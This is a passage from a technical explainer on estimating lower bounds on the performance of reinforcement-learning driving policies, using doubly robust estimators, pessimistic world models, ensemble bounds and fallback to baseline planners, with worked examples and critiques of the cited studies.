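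Fixing either problem requires data in which drivers took the new actions for reasons unrelated to the traffic, for example on a test track or through randomized maneuvers. More data from ordinary driving won't fix them.

### Using logged returns to correct the model

Where the logs do contain the new policy's actions, developers can combine the two approaches. They start with the model's prediction and use weighted records only to correct its errors. This is the *doubly robust* estimator, which Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended from single decisions to sequences. For each logged drive, one works backward from the last step:

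$$\hat V_t = \hat v(s_t) + \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad \hat V_{T+1} = 0.$$

Here $\hat q(s,a)$ is the model's prediction of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards, and $\hat v(s)$ is the average of those predictions over the actions the new policy might take. The estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over all drives.

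In the one-step left turn, braking has a return of 0.9 and a weight of 3, and going has a return of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. Suppose the model predicts returns of 0.8 for braking and 0.6 for going, which are 0.1 too low and 0.1 too high. The model's own estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. Each record of braking adds a correction of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and each record of going adds 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05.

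| Brakings in ten records | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.81 |

The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation is a seventh of what it was, because the weights now multiply errors of 0.1 instead of whole returns. With 100 records, the rough 95% lower bound rises from 0.58 to about 0.72.

This correction works only for actions that appear in the logs. If the new policy also creeps into the junction 10% of the time and no logged driver did, nothing corrects the model's prediction for creeping. If the model predicts a return of 0.9 for creeping, the estimate is 0.78, even when creeping always causes a crash and the true value is 0.69. The capped bound from reweighting is safer here because it assigns the worst possible return to actions missing from the logs.

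The estimator also does not solve the problem of long trajectories. It removes the noise from the logged driver's choice of action, but the weights still multiply the randomness of the traffic. Jiang and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no unbiased estimator can avoid this, even one with perfect predictions.

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator on mountain car with 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps, repeating each test more than 4,000 times. With a suitable split of the data between fitting the model and correcting it, the estimator's error was smaller than that of either weighted method for all four policies they evaluated. In a sailing task with 2,500 trajectories, self-normalized weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four cases. When they used lower bounds to choose new policies, they accepted better policies with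 doubly robust bounds than with bounds from weights alone. With 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust bounds were also at least as good for rejecting deliberately bad policies. The data for fitting the model must be separate from the data for correcting it, but one can use all the data for both purposes by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

*Bootstrapping with Models* bootstraps a version that also divides by the total weight. With small logs, this version's estimate is biased toward the logged drivers' performance. If humans average 0.8 and the new policy 0.7, the bound may be above 0.7. That is harmless if the policy has to beat the humans, because the bound will still be below 0.8, but it could lead to wrongly approving the policy against a fixed requirement of 0.75. The paper recommends this version when the model's quality is unknown, and the model alone when the new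 policy is deterministic or the logged drivers' action probabilities are unknown.

### The worst traffic that the data allow

One can also make the simulation pessimistic wherever the model lacks data. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, do this with a method named HAMBO. Their model gives a predicted next state $\mu$ and a measure $\sigma$ of how uncertain that prediction is for lack of data. A second program, the *adversary*, then shifts the prediction within the uncertainty:

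$$s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\eta(s_t,a_t)\,\sigma(s_t,a_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The factor $\beta$ sets the width of the allowed range, and the noise represents the ordinary unpredictability of traffic. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train the adversary to choose the $\eta$ that minimizes the new policy's return, and this minimum is the lower bound.

The bound is valid with 95% confidence if there is a 95% probability that the true next state lies within the allowed range for all states and actions at once. The bound doesn't require coverage. If the new policy does something that the logged drivers never did, $\sigma$ should be large there, which gives the adversary more freedom and lowers the bound.

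In a toy problem that shows how HAMBO differs from an ordinary model, a point has to travel around a circular danger zone of radius 1. The logged policy stayed well clear of the zone, but the evaluation policy cut through its edge, passing 0.96 from the center. A model fitted to 50 data points predicted that the evaluation policy would miss the zone, while HAMBO found a path within the model's uncertainty that entered it. The example fairly illustrates the danger of trusting the model's prediction, but it tests only one unsafe policy, so it doesn't measure how many safe ones HAMBO would reject.

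Rothfuss and colleagues also tested HAMBO on three standard simulated control tasks, using between 10,000 and 4 million recorded transitions. All of HAMBO's bounds were below the true return, and they got closer to it with more data. Ordinary models often overestimated the return, especially for a one-legged hopping robot. But each setting had only five repeats, and a method that failed 20% of the time would still pass all five about a third of the time.

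Long trajectories make the bounds looser. Suppose the model's prediction of an oncoming car's position can be off by 0.1 meters per step. Over 100 steps, the adversary can bring that car 10 meters closer than predicted, whereas random errors of that size would mostly cancel and add up to less than a meter. On one task with 400 steps, two of the three versions gave bounds too low to fit on the researchers' chart. Training several networks and making the adversary choose one for the whole drive, instead of switching at every step, can limit the pessimism. This version still gave valid bounds in the tests.

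For driving, the main doubt is whether $\sigma$ is large enough in the situations that matter. Neural networks don't guarantee this, so the researchers rescale the uncertainty on held-out data. But that data also comes from the old policy, and a model that is well calibrated for cautious turns can still be overconfident about bold ones.

### Bounds from the Bellman equation

It is possible to avoid both weights and a traffic model by bounding the new policy's value function directly. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the new policy. The true function satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

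$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action drawn from the new policy. In other words, the value now must equal the next reward plus the discounted value afterwards. For a single logged step the two sides differ by chance, but over many steps the differences should average out.

*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calculates how large the differences could be by chance. The lower bound is then the lowest expected return given by any sufficiently smooth function that stays within that limit. The method doesn't need the logged drivers' action probabilities. Because it allows for dependence between successive steps, it can count 1,000 turns of 100 steps as 100,000 records, while the capped bound counts them as 1,000. If the log has little data on the new policy's actions,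 many functions fit and the bound is low. The recorded state has to include everything that affects what happens next, so an unlogged turn signal would make this bound unreliable too.

### Correcting simulated drives with real ones

Once a policy is safe enough for limited road trials, developers can measure the simulator's errors directly. They recreate each road drive in simulation and compare the results. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, describe the basic formula, known as *prediction-powered inference*:

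$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f_i\big).$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ simulated drives. The second is the average difference between the road result $Y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ over $n$ paired drives.

Suppose the new policy succeeds in 97% of 10,000 simulated drives, and 200 paired drives turn out as follows:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
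|---|---|---|
| **Success on the road** | 187 | 1 |
| **Failure on the road** | 7 | 5 |

Seven drives fail only on the road and one only in simulation, so the correction is (1 − 7) / 200 = −3 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 94%. The differences have a variance of 8/200 − 0.03² = 0.0391. Adding the small uncertainty of the simulated average gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0391}{200} + \frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0141,$$

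and a 95% lower bound of 94% − 1.645 × 1.41%, or about 91.7%. The 200 road drives alone, with 12 failures, also give an estimate of 94%, but their lower bound is 91.2%.

That is a modest gain for 10,000 simulated drives. Getting the same precision without simulation would take about 284 road drives, so the simulator has saved 84. A million simulated drives would save only about four more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

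The gain depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree drive by drive. If the simulator had failed in six drives but never in the same ones as the real car, the corrected estimate would still be 94%, but the bound would fall to 90.5%, lower than the bound without the simulator. Statisticians avoid this loss by treating the simulation as a *control variate*. They multiply the simulated results by a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller when agreement is poor. With the best factor and plenty of simulated drives, the variance of the road average falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between road and simulation. The correlation in the table is 0.57, which removes about a third of the variance. To cut road drives by 90%, developers would need a correlation of 0.95. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) notes that developers should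 set the factor from separate data or account for having estimated it.

The formula is unreliable for rare failures. If all 200 pairs agreed, the correction and its estimated variance would both be zero, and the bound would be 96.7%. But if 1% of drives failed only on the road, the true success rate would be 96%, below this bound, and 200 pairs would still show no disagreement about 13% of the time. The paired drives must also be a random sample of the situations that the 10,000 simulations represent, and developers must not have tuned the simulator on those drives.

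When the new policy has not yet driven on the road, Mandyam and colleagues use the weighted return of a logged drive in place of each road result, and compare it with simulations of the new policy from the same starting state. They tested this on inventory management, sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot and real hospital records. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of 25 or 50 repeats. Adding simulated runs to the log as if they were real gave much narrower intervals, which missed the true value in all four tests. For the robot, an ordinary doubly robust estimate with a badly fitted value function gave an interval 5.5 × 10³¹ wide around a true value of about 1,976.

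The corrected intervals were only sometimes narrower than the best intervals from weights alone. They were about a fifth narrower in the sepsis test, less than 1% narrower in the inventory test, and slightly wider in the other two. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever interval is narrower, but choosing after seeing both can push the coverage below 95%. The method also depends on accurate action probabilities, which is a concern for logs of human driving. When the researchers shifted most of the probabilities by 0.02 from their true value of 0.09, coverage fell from 96% to 82%.

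### World models that generate video

The newest traffic models are *generative world models*, neural networks that produce video of what the car's cameras would see after each action. Developers like them because they make it possible to test the whole system, including its perception. But there is no recording to check a generated future against. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence and say that a model's evaluation of a policy should count toward a safety case only at the highest level.

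| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model detects and refuses anything outside them |
| L3 | Failures can be traced to either the model or the policy |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, simulated results predict real ones |

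They measured the lower levels on two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 clips and eight types of maneuver. Vista's video was more realistic by the standard measure (151 against 159, where lower is better), but Epona followed commands much better. Epona carried out the commanded maneuver in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Epona's average deviation from the commanded path stayed within half a lane width for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6 seconds.

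Two models are too few to establish how often realism and obedience diverge, and the researchers did not run both in quite the same way. The absolute figures are still discouraging, because both models were poor at starting and stopping, the main decisions in an unprotected left turn, which can take ten seconds. Neither model reached L2, because the tests did not compare its reactions with real physics or check whether it would reject unfamiliar inputs.

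A model that fails this standard may still be good enough to rank policies. If it overrates one planner by 0.10 and another by 0.08, the estimated difference between them is off by only 0.02. Ariq and Ahmad show that the error in a comparison is exactly the difference between the two policies' errors, so any error they share cancels. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, one walking and one running, and ranked them with a learned model of the motion. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.800 for walking and 0.962 for running, so about 10% and 2% of pairs were in the wrong order. In the walking task, the model misordered 4% of pairs from the same training run but 19% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. Successive releases of one planner may therefore be easier to rank than unrelated designs, although the running task did not show the same pattern.

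The model ranked the policies well, but it did not make real tests more informative. The researchers ran pairs of policies from the same starting conditions, hoping that the model's errors for the two would be correlated. The correlations were only 0.007 and 0.090, probably because different policies soon end up in different situations. With eight real tests per policy, the method could certify a winner in 13% of the running comparisons and none of the walking ones.

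Choosing the top-ranked policy is also riskier than the correlations suggest, because the model may have overestimated that policy's performance. In the walking task, the loss from choosing the policy the model ranked first rose from 4.7% to 8.3% as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32.

The results were worst when Ariq and Ahmad trained policies further inside the model. They gave ten policies per task 500 more training steps there, and on average the policies' real performance fell by much more than the model predicted. One running policy dropped from 329 points to 150 in the real task while its score in the model rose from 372 to 373. A driving team that trains its planner in a learned traffic model should therefore use that model only to shortlist candidates, and base the lower bound on drives it did not use for training.

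## Flagging scenarios where the lower bound is low

Developers also compute a lower bound on the return for each scenario and investigate the scenarios with the lowest bounds, because a bound on the average return doesn't show where the policy is unreliable.

### From one bound to hundreds

Sorting the logged drives by scenario and applying the capped bound to each group leaves too few drives per group for a useful bound. In the earlier worked example, 10,000 drives gave a bound of 0.84. Divided evenly among 300 scenarios, that is about 33 drives each. With the same mean, spread and cap, the bound for each scenario would be about −5.2, which is uninformative because the return can't fall below 0. A lower cap would help, but not enough. Real logs are also uneven, with thousands of ordinary gaps and perhaps no record of the scenario that matters most.

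Developers can use a transition model to estimate the return even for a scenario nobody has recorded, because what the model learns from common turns carries over to rare ones. That estimate is an extrapolation, so they need to know how far to trust it. Zhou and colleagues measure this by training several models and checking how much they disagree.

### The long-tail rate

Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the true expected return when the car is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Zhou and colleagues look for a number $Q_L$, computed from the logged data $D$, for which

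$$P\big(Q_\pi(s,a) \ge Q_L(s,a,D) \,\big|\, D\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The *long-tail rate* is the negative of this lower bound, $L = -Q_L$, so a high rate means the data can't rule out a bad outcome.

The long-tail rate is measured in reward points, although the paper's abstract describes it as indicating the probability of safety-critical events. A rate of 200 means that the expected return might be as low as −200; for scale, the penalty for a collision is 500 points. The paper is also inconsistent about the rate's sign. By its definition, the planner should choose the action with the lowest rate, but in several passages the planner chooses the highest, and the results describe the rate as low in risky cases. Those passages make sense only if "rate" means the bound itself. The bound is simpler to use than the rate because a low bound always means danger.

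The calculation is a small version of the earlier model bootstrap. Zhou and colleagues resample the log $n$ times and train one neural network on each dataset, starting from different random weights. Each network predicts the mean and spread of the other road users' next positions and speeds. They simulate the policy several times in each network, beginning in the scenario's initial state, and average the returns separately for each network. Instead of a percentile of thousands of averages, they take the lowest of the $n$ averages as the bound:

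$$Q_L(s,a) = \min_{i=1,\ldots,n} \hat Q_\pi(s,a,T_i),$$

where $T_i$ is the $i$-th network. The networks don't have to learn how the car itself moves, because engineers can measure that separately. Zhou and colleagues also restrict the predictions to places that a road user could physically reach, which stops an untrained network from making an oncoming car jump sideways.

Each network accounts for ordinary chance, such as whether a particular driver yields. This *aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much data researchers collect. The differences between networks reflect *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the limited data in the log and shrinks as more is added. When the log contains many similar turns, the resampled datasets produce nearly the same network, so the minimum is close to the average. When it contains few, the networks differ more and the minimum falls.

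Averaging removes the randomness within each network, so the bound responds much more to missing data than to a small, well-understood danger. Like the overall bound, it hides rare crashes, because one crash in 1,000 attempts lowers it by only half a point.

### Choosing the action with the highest minimum

Zhou and colleagues use the bound while the car is driving. Their *dynamically conservative planner* computes it for each of its ten candidate policies, the nine paths and the emergency stop, and takes the action with the highest bound:

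$$a = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{i} \hat Q_\pi(s,a_\pi,T_i).$$

Suppose five networks give the following returns for a left turn, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Situation and action | Five estimates | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gap, go | 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Familiar gap, brake | 0.70, 0.69, 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar gap, go | 0.92, 0.90, 0.35, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
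| Unfamiliar gap, brake | 0.66, 0.68, 0.65, 0.67, 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The dynamically conservative planner goes at the familiar gap. A planner that maximizes the average would also go at the unfamiliar gap, but the conservative planner brakes there because one of the five networks predicts that the oncoming car will speed up. The conservative planner needs no separate rule for when to be careful, since braking has nearly the same result whatever the other driver does.

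Developers evaluating a finished policy should compute the bound for the action that policy would take, not for the best action available. If the policy goes at the unfamiliar gap, its bound there is 0.35, and the 0.65 for braking is irrelevant. Developers should record the average as well as the minimum. A low minimum with a high average, as here, means they need more data on this kind of gap. If both are low, the networks consistently predict that the policy will drive badly, so the policy needs work.

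### The test in CARLA

Zhou and colleagues generated 300 cases of the unprotected left turn by randomly varying the other vehicles' starting positions, their speeds (up to 20 km/h) and whether they would turn left or right. They varied how much training data each case had, so the planner could practice some cases hundreds of times, others a few times and some never. In testing, each planner drove every case 50 times, a total of 15,000 turns per planner, among simulated drivers that reacted to it.

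The planner was compared with two baselines that had the same candidate actions. The efficient baseline takes the action with the highest expected return, as estimated by a single network. The conservative baseline avoids every place that another road user could reach. "Safety" is the share of turns without a collision. Rare cases are those whose estimated long-tail rate passed a threshold.

| Planner | Safety, all cases | Safety, rare cases | Speed, all cases | Speed, rare cases | Speed, typical cases |
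|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient baseline | 96.57% | 93.97% | 4.953 m/s | 4.562 m/s | 5.247 m/s |
| Conservative baseline | 100% | 100% | 1.019 m/s | 0.798 m/s | 2.849 m/s |
| Dynamically conservative | 100% | 100% | 3.951 m/s | 1.571 m/s | 4.947 m/s |

The efficient baseline crashed in about 515 of its 15,000 turns, all in rare cases. The dynamically conservative planner avoided every collision and was nearly four times as fast as the conservative baseline. In one case with 218 training episodes, its networks made similar predictions and the planner drove like the efficient baseline. In another case with 17 training episodes, the predictions were scattered and the planner braked, while the efficient baseline kept slightly to the right to try to pass the other car and hit it.

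The columns for rare and typical cases need some caution, because no single division of the 300 cases reproduces the overall speeds for all three planners. Rare cases would have to make up 43% of the total for the efficient baseline, 89% for the conservative baseline and 30% for the dynamically conservative planner. Perhaps the researchers classified the cases separately for each planner. The overall figures are safer to compare because they don't depend on the division.

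Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of networks. With one network, the planner is the same as the efficient baseline. The last column of the next table comes from a simple calculation about the minimum, not the experiment.

| Networks | Safety | Speed | Chance that the true return is below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.57% | 4.953 m/s | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 99.2% | 4.569 m/s | 1 in 3 |
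| 5 | 100% | 3.951 m/s | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 100% | 3.398 m/s | 1 in 11 |
| 15 | 100% | 3.205 m/s | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 100% | 3.186 m/s | 1 in 21 |

Adding a second network produced most of the safety gain. Adding more than five only made the car drive more slowly, because an extra network can lower the minimum but never raise it. An ordinary graphics card ran the planner with 20 networks at ten decisions a second, so computing time was not an obstacle.

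### How much confidence the minimum provides

The definition of the long-tail rate includes an error rate $\delta$, but the calculation never uses it. The confidence level results from the chosen number of networks and is not set in advance to a value such as 95% or 99%.

For a rough estimate of the bound's confidence level, suppose the true return and the five estimates are *exchangeable*, so each of the six numbers is equally likely to be the lowest. The true return is then below all five estimates one time in six, so their minimum is a lower bound with 83% confidence. With $n$ networks, the chance that the true return is below the minimum is $1/(n+1)$, so 95% confidence requires at least 19 networks. The five that were "sufficient" in CARLA are far too few for the usual 95% standard.

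Even this is optimistic if the networks share an error, which resampling can't reveal. Choosing among actions also weakens the bound, because the planner favors actions whose bounds happen to be too high. If ten actions were equally good and the errors in their bounds were independent, the highest of the ten bounds, each computed from five networks, would be too high 84% of the time. The actual figure is probably much lower, because the same networks evaluate all ten actions and the errors in the bounds are similar.

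The bounds held more often than this arithmetic predicts. Zhou and colleagues estimated the efficient baseline's true return in each case by running it many times, and their chart shows the bound below the true return in all 300 cases. If the estimates were exchangeable, about 50 bounds would be too high on average with five networks, and about 14 with 20. The random starting weights may have made the networks disagree more than the data alone would, which would make the bound more cautious. But all 300 bounds come from the same log and the same set of networks, so they are closer to one test than to 300. To measure the confidence properly, the researchers would have to collect new logs and retrain the networks many times, then count how often the bounds were too high.

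### What 100% safety leaves open

If a planner completes 50 turns in one case without a collision, its crash rate in that case could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Over all 15,000 turns, the upper limit on its average crash rate is about 0.02%, or 200 crashes per million turns, which is more than a hundred times the budget of 1.5 per million derived earlier for left turns. The test is good evidence that the planner is safer than the efficient baseline, but no evidence that it is safe enough to release.

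Zhou and colleagues excluded cases where no action could have prevented a collision, so a perfect score is possible. This exclusion is reasonable for comparing planners but not for estimating a crash rate on the road.

The safety measure probably also favors hesitation, because a car that stands still until the episode ends doesn't collide. On a real road, a robotaxi that stops halfway across a junction may well cause a crash behind it. The planner's speed in the riskiest cases was zero, and the researchers concede that planning for the worst case can leave a car stuck. They argue that it will move again once its confidence recovers, but they don't report how many turns it completed.

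The rare cases in this test also resembled the common ones. The same random generator produced both, and they differed only in how often the planner had trained on them. A network trained on other left turns can therefore make reasonable predictions about the rare ones. The test included no wrong-way drivers, pedestrians running out or mattresses on the road, which are the events for which developers would most like a warning. Developers can test whether the bounds fall for unfamiliar events by withholding a whole category from the training data, such as every turn with a cyclist, and then checking the bounds when cyclists appear.

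### Handing over to a baseline policy

A car can switch to an older, simpler policy when the learned one is unreliable, instead of choosing among many candidate actions. *Centaur* (2025) describes this fallback layer as common in industry. It appeals to companies because they already know how the older policy drives, so they don't have to trust the new one everywhere at once.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, paired a reinforcement-learning policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy takes over only when the rules seem to be having difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. They calculate the confidence from the training records with the central limit theorem, which makes an average approximately normal once it covers enough records. In its simplest form, the confidence that the learned policy is better than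 the baseline is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\bar x_r - \bar x_b}{\sqrt{s_r^2/n_r + s_b^2/n_b}}\right),$$

where $\bar x$, $s$ and $n$ are the average return, its standard deviation and the number of records for each policy, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the learned policy averages 0.80 over 25 attempts at some maneuver and the baseline 0.70 over 100, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. The confidence is 93%. With only four attempts by the learned policy it would be 74%, and the car would probably keep to the rules.

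In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone. But the normal approximation is least accurate when there are few records, which is when the car needs a warning. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, four successes in four attempts have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives almost complete confidence. A learned policy that only matched a baseline with a 70% success rate would still have a 24% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

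### Ten networks and a count of past attempts

The group behind the dynamically conservative planner later replaced this formula with an ensemble. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), they train ten networks on different samples of the data. These networks don't predict traffic but directly estimate the return of each action. The car follows the learned policy only if three conditions hold:

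- The average of the ten estimates is at least as high for the learned action as for the baseline's.
- More than a chosen share of the networks rate the learned action higher.
- The training process has used both actions in similar states at least a chosen number of times.

Otherwise the car follows the baseline, a planner that generates seven candidate paths, discards any that would hit another vehicle if the other vehicles kept going straight, and picks the best-scoring path from the rest. If none is left, the car brakes. The researchers call the method *uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning*.

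The test was an unprotected left turn at a T-junction in CARLA, with 1,000 attempts for each stage of training. An attempt failed if the car crashed or stood still for about five seconds, which is a better measure than collisions alone. The learned policy alone was worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps. The combination of the learned policy and the baseline was better than the baseline at every stage, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training. In one recorded turn, the networks' outputs suddenly diverged for an action that training had never covered. The baseline braked almost to a standstill, and the learned policy took over again less than half a second later and finished the turn.

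That is a convincing improvement over switching the learned policy on too early, but the final version still failed in about 52 of 1,000 attempts, and the published rate doesn't separate crashes from stalls. The conditions also only compare the learned policy with the baseline. If both are likely to crash, the car may not switch, and switching wouldn't help much. The baseline fails in about a third of left turns, so switching to it doesn't guarantee safety. Developers who want an alarm should therefore also check whether the value of the better action meets a fixed requirement.

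Disagreement alone distinguished familiar from unfamiliar examples only weakly. The variance among the ten estimates was 0.005 in an example the networks had trained on 431 times, 0.013 in one they had trained on 38 times and 0.017 in one they had never seen. A difference of only three or four times makes it hard to pick a cutoff, which is a good argument for the separate count of past attempts. Setting that count to zero made the planner worse, as did setting it above about 80.

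The researchers set both cutoffs by hand, and the share of votes is not a probability. By the same argument as for the minimum, even a unanimous vote of ten networks supports only about 91% confidence. In the tests, requiring a share larger than 0.4 lowered the success rate, because the fully trained policy was usually better than the baseline and the stricter rule kept it from acting. The best setting depends on how good the two policies are, so developers need to choose it again for each release, on data they don't use for the final evaluation.

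A handover rule also changes the policy being evaluated, which becomes the combination of the learned policy, the baseline and the rule for switching between them. A lower bound on the learned policy's return doesn't apply to that combination, so developers should evaluate the combination by simulation or by reweighting the logged data. They should also report how often the baseline was in control. If it made 90% of the decisions, a good result is mostly evidence about the baseline.

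### Road demonstrations

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this line of work to a real vehicle in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. More training sometimes makes a reinforcement learning policy worse. Their method, DCARL, is meant to let a car learn from the data it collects while driving, never get worse with more training and always at least match its default policy. The contributor notes credit two of the researchers with a technique based on the "worst confidence value", which suggests that DCARL takes a minimum, as the dynamically conservative planner does.

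They report that DCARL met both aims in simulations and on an experimental vehicle, and they demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* called it an innovation that could resolve self-driving safety concerns. A demonstration shows that the method runs on a real car with real sensors, but it can't support Xinhua's claim, because measuring how often a competent system crashes takes far more driving than any demonstration includes.

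A guarantee of steady improvement can hold only with some probability, and only if the method's estimates are as accurate as the guarantee requires. The risk of accepting a harmful update accumulates over repeated updates, as it does over repeated tests of new policies.

### When the confidence measures luck instead of ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use a policy learned from a person as the baseline. In the first stage of their method, C-HAC, a human supervisor watches the car drive in a simulator and takes the wheel when necessary, and the car learns to imitate those corrections. In the second stage, a copy of the resulting policy goes on learning by trial and error. A network predicts the mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return for each policy's action, and the car uses the self-taught policy only if

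$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}}\right) > 0.85,$$

where $r$ stands for the self-taught policy and $g$ for the human-guided one.

In the simulator MetaDrive, C-HAC reached the destination in 91% of test drives, compared with 83% for the human-guided policy alone and 77% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method. It had 0.16 crashes per drive, compared with 0.31 and 0.47. The human drivers who supplied comparison data reached the destination in 97% of drives but had 0.39 crashes per drive. Training C-HAC involved about 176 crashes, compared with about 7,400 for the best ordinary method.

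The switching rule contributed to this. When the second stage began, performance fell by 70% if the car kept learning from reward with no human-guided policy to fall back on. It fell by 50% if the car switched whenever the self-taught policy's mean was higher, and by 20% with the 85% requirement. Li and colleagues repeated the C-HAC runs only three times, but these differences are large.

The formula doesn't divide by the number of records, as the one from the central limit theorem does. Its $\sigma$ measures how much returns vary between drives, not the uncertainty in the network's estimate of their mean. In the earlier example, with means of 0.80 and 0.70 and standard deviations of 0.3, the result is 59%. It would still be 59% after a million attempts, even though that much data would establish that the self-taught policy was better. A score that is too high is more dangerous. The network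 can predict a high mean and a small spread for a situation missing from its training data, and the resulting high score would make the car switch to the self-taught policy. C-HAC is a sensible way to stabilize training, but its confidence score is not a reliable way to find unfamiliar scenarios.

The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't fix this. Under the guarantee as printed, the combined policy beats the human-guided one by an amount that grows with the largest possible variance of the returns, so noisier driving would guarantee a bigger improvement. The proof treats the network's estimates as the true values, and it uses the largest possible variance at a step where only the smallest would give a valid lower bound.

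Li and colleagues also trained a small vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 decisions, or between two and three hours of driving. The vehicle then completed the training route, and on a second route it drove around an obstacle, passed a parked vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. As with DCARL, this shows the method can work outside a simulator, but they give no crash or takeover rate for the test drives.

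### Work from 2026

Newer methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains several networks that each predict a whole distribution of returns. Disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty from missing data, and the spread of each distribution measures uncertainty from chance. Together they determine how much slack the car's safety constraint has. The policy also corrects the main fault in C-HAC's score by maximizing a risk-averse average that gives more weight to the worst outcomes, so a small, well-understood crash risk counts for more than it does in the ensemble minimum.

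Ensembles are still the usual way to detect unfamiliar situations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. As an alternative to taking the minimum, it describes subtracting a penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the reward at each step, where $u$ is typically the largest standard deviation in the ensemble. Developers can adjust $\lambda$ more finely than the number of networks, but $\lambda$ is no more closely tied to a stated confidence level.

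An ensemble is useful only if its members' predictions can differ. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), which models traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles, trains each network on a different random part of the data in every round so that they don't all learn similar solutions. According to the paper, the networks' predictions generally agree where the data is plentiful. But agreement doesn't show that the data is plentiful, because the predictions of networks with the same design can also agree where they have no data.

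The length of a handover also matters. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving policy in training gets advice from an expert when its networks disagree. Advice that lasted one step at a time made little difference. The success rate was 67.3% with advice and 67.0% with the ordinary learning method in moderately dense traffic, and 52.7% and 55.3% respectively in the densest traffic. The best setting kept the expert in control for five steps and then waited five steps before asking again. Longer handovers plausibly help because a car gains little from braking for a tenth of a second and then accelerating.

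The Tsinghua group has meanwhile turned to differences between places. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, store a compact summary of how people drive in each region, including how readily they yield and how small a gap they accept, and give it to one shared policy when the car enters that region. They require the policy to do at least as well in every region as a baseline without the local information:

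$$V^{(l)}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \cdot, l)\big) \ge V^{(l)}(\pi_b) \quad \text{for every region } l,$$

where $V^{(l)}$ is the expected return in region $l$. This is a requirement for each region instead of one for the average, which is the right form. But it is a design goal, and the planner doesn't compute a confidence bound to check it. In CARLA tests with several regions, it was safer and more comfortable than the planners they compared it with. A district that no one has logged has no stored summary, so developers expanding into one would still need a separate alarm.

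## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the alarm

Developers turn the lower bound for each scenario into an alarm by choosing an *alarm threshold* and flagging any scenario whose bound falls below it. The alarm can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure without an alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm for a scenario the policy would have handled. Raising the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so developers have to decide how many of each they can accept.

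### Thresholds set by hand

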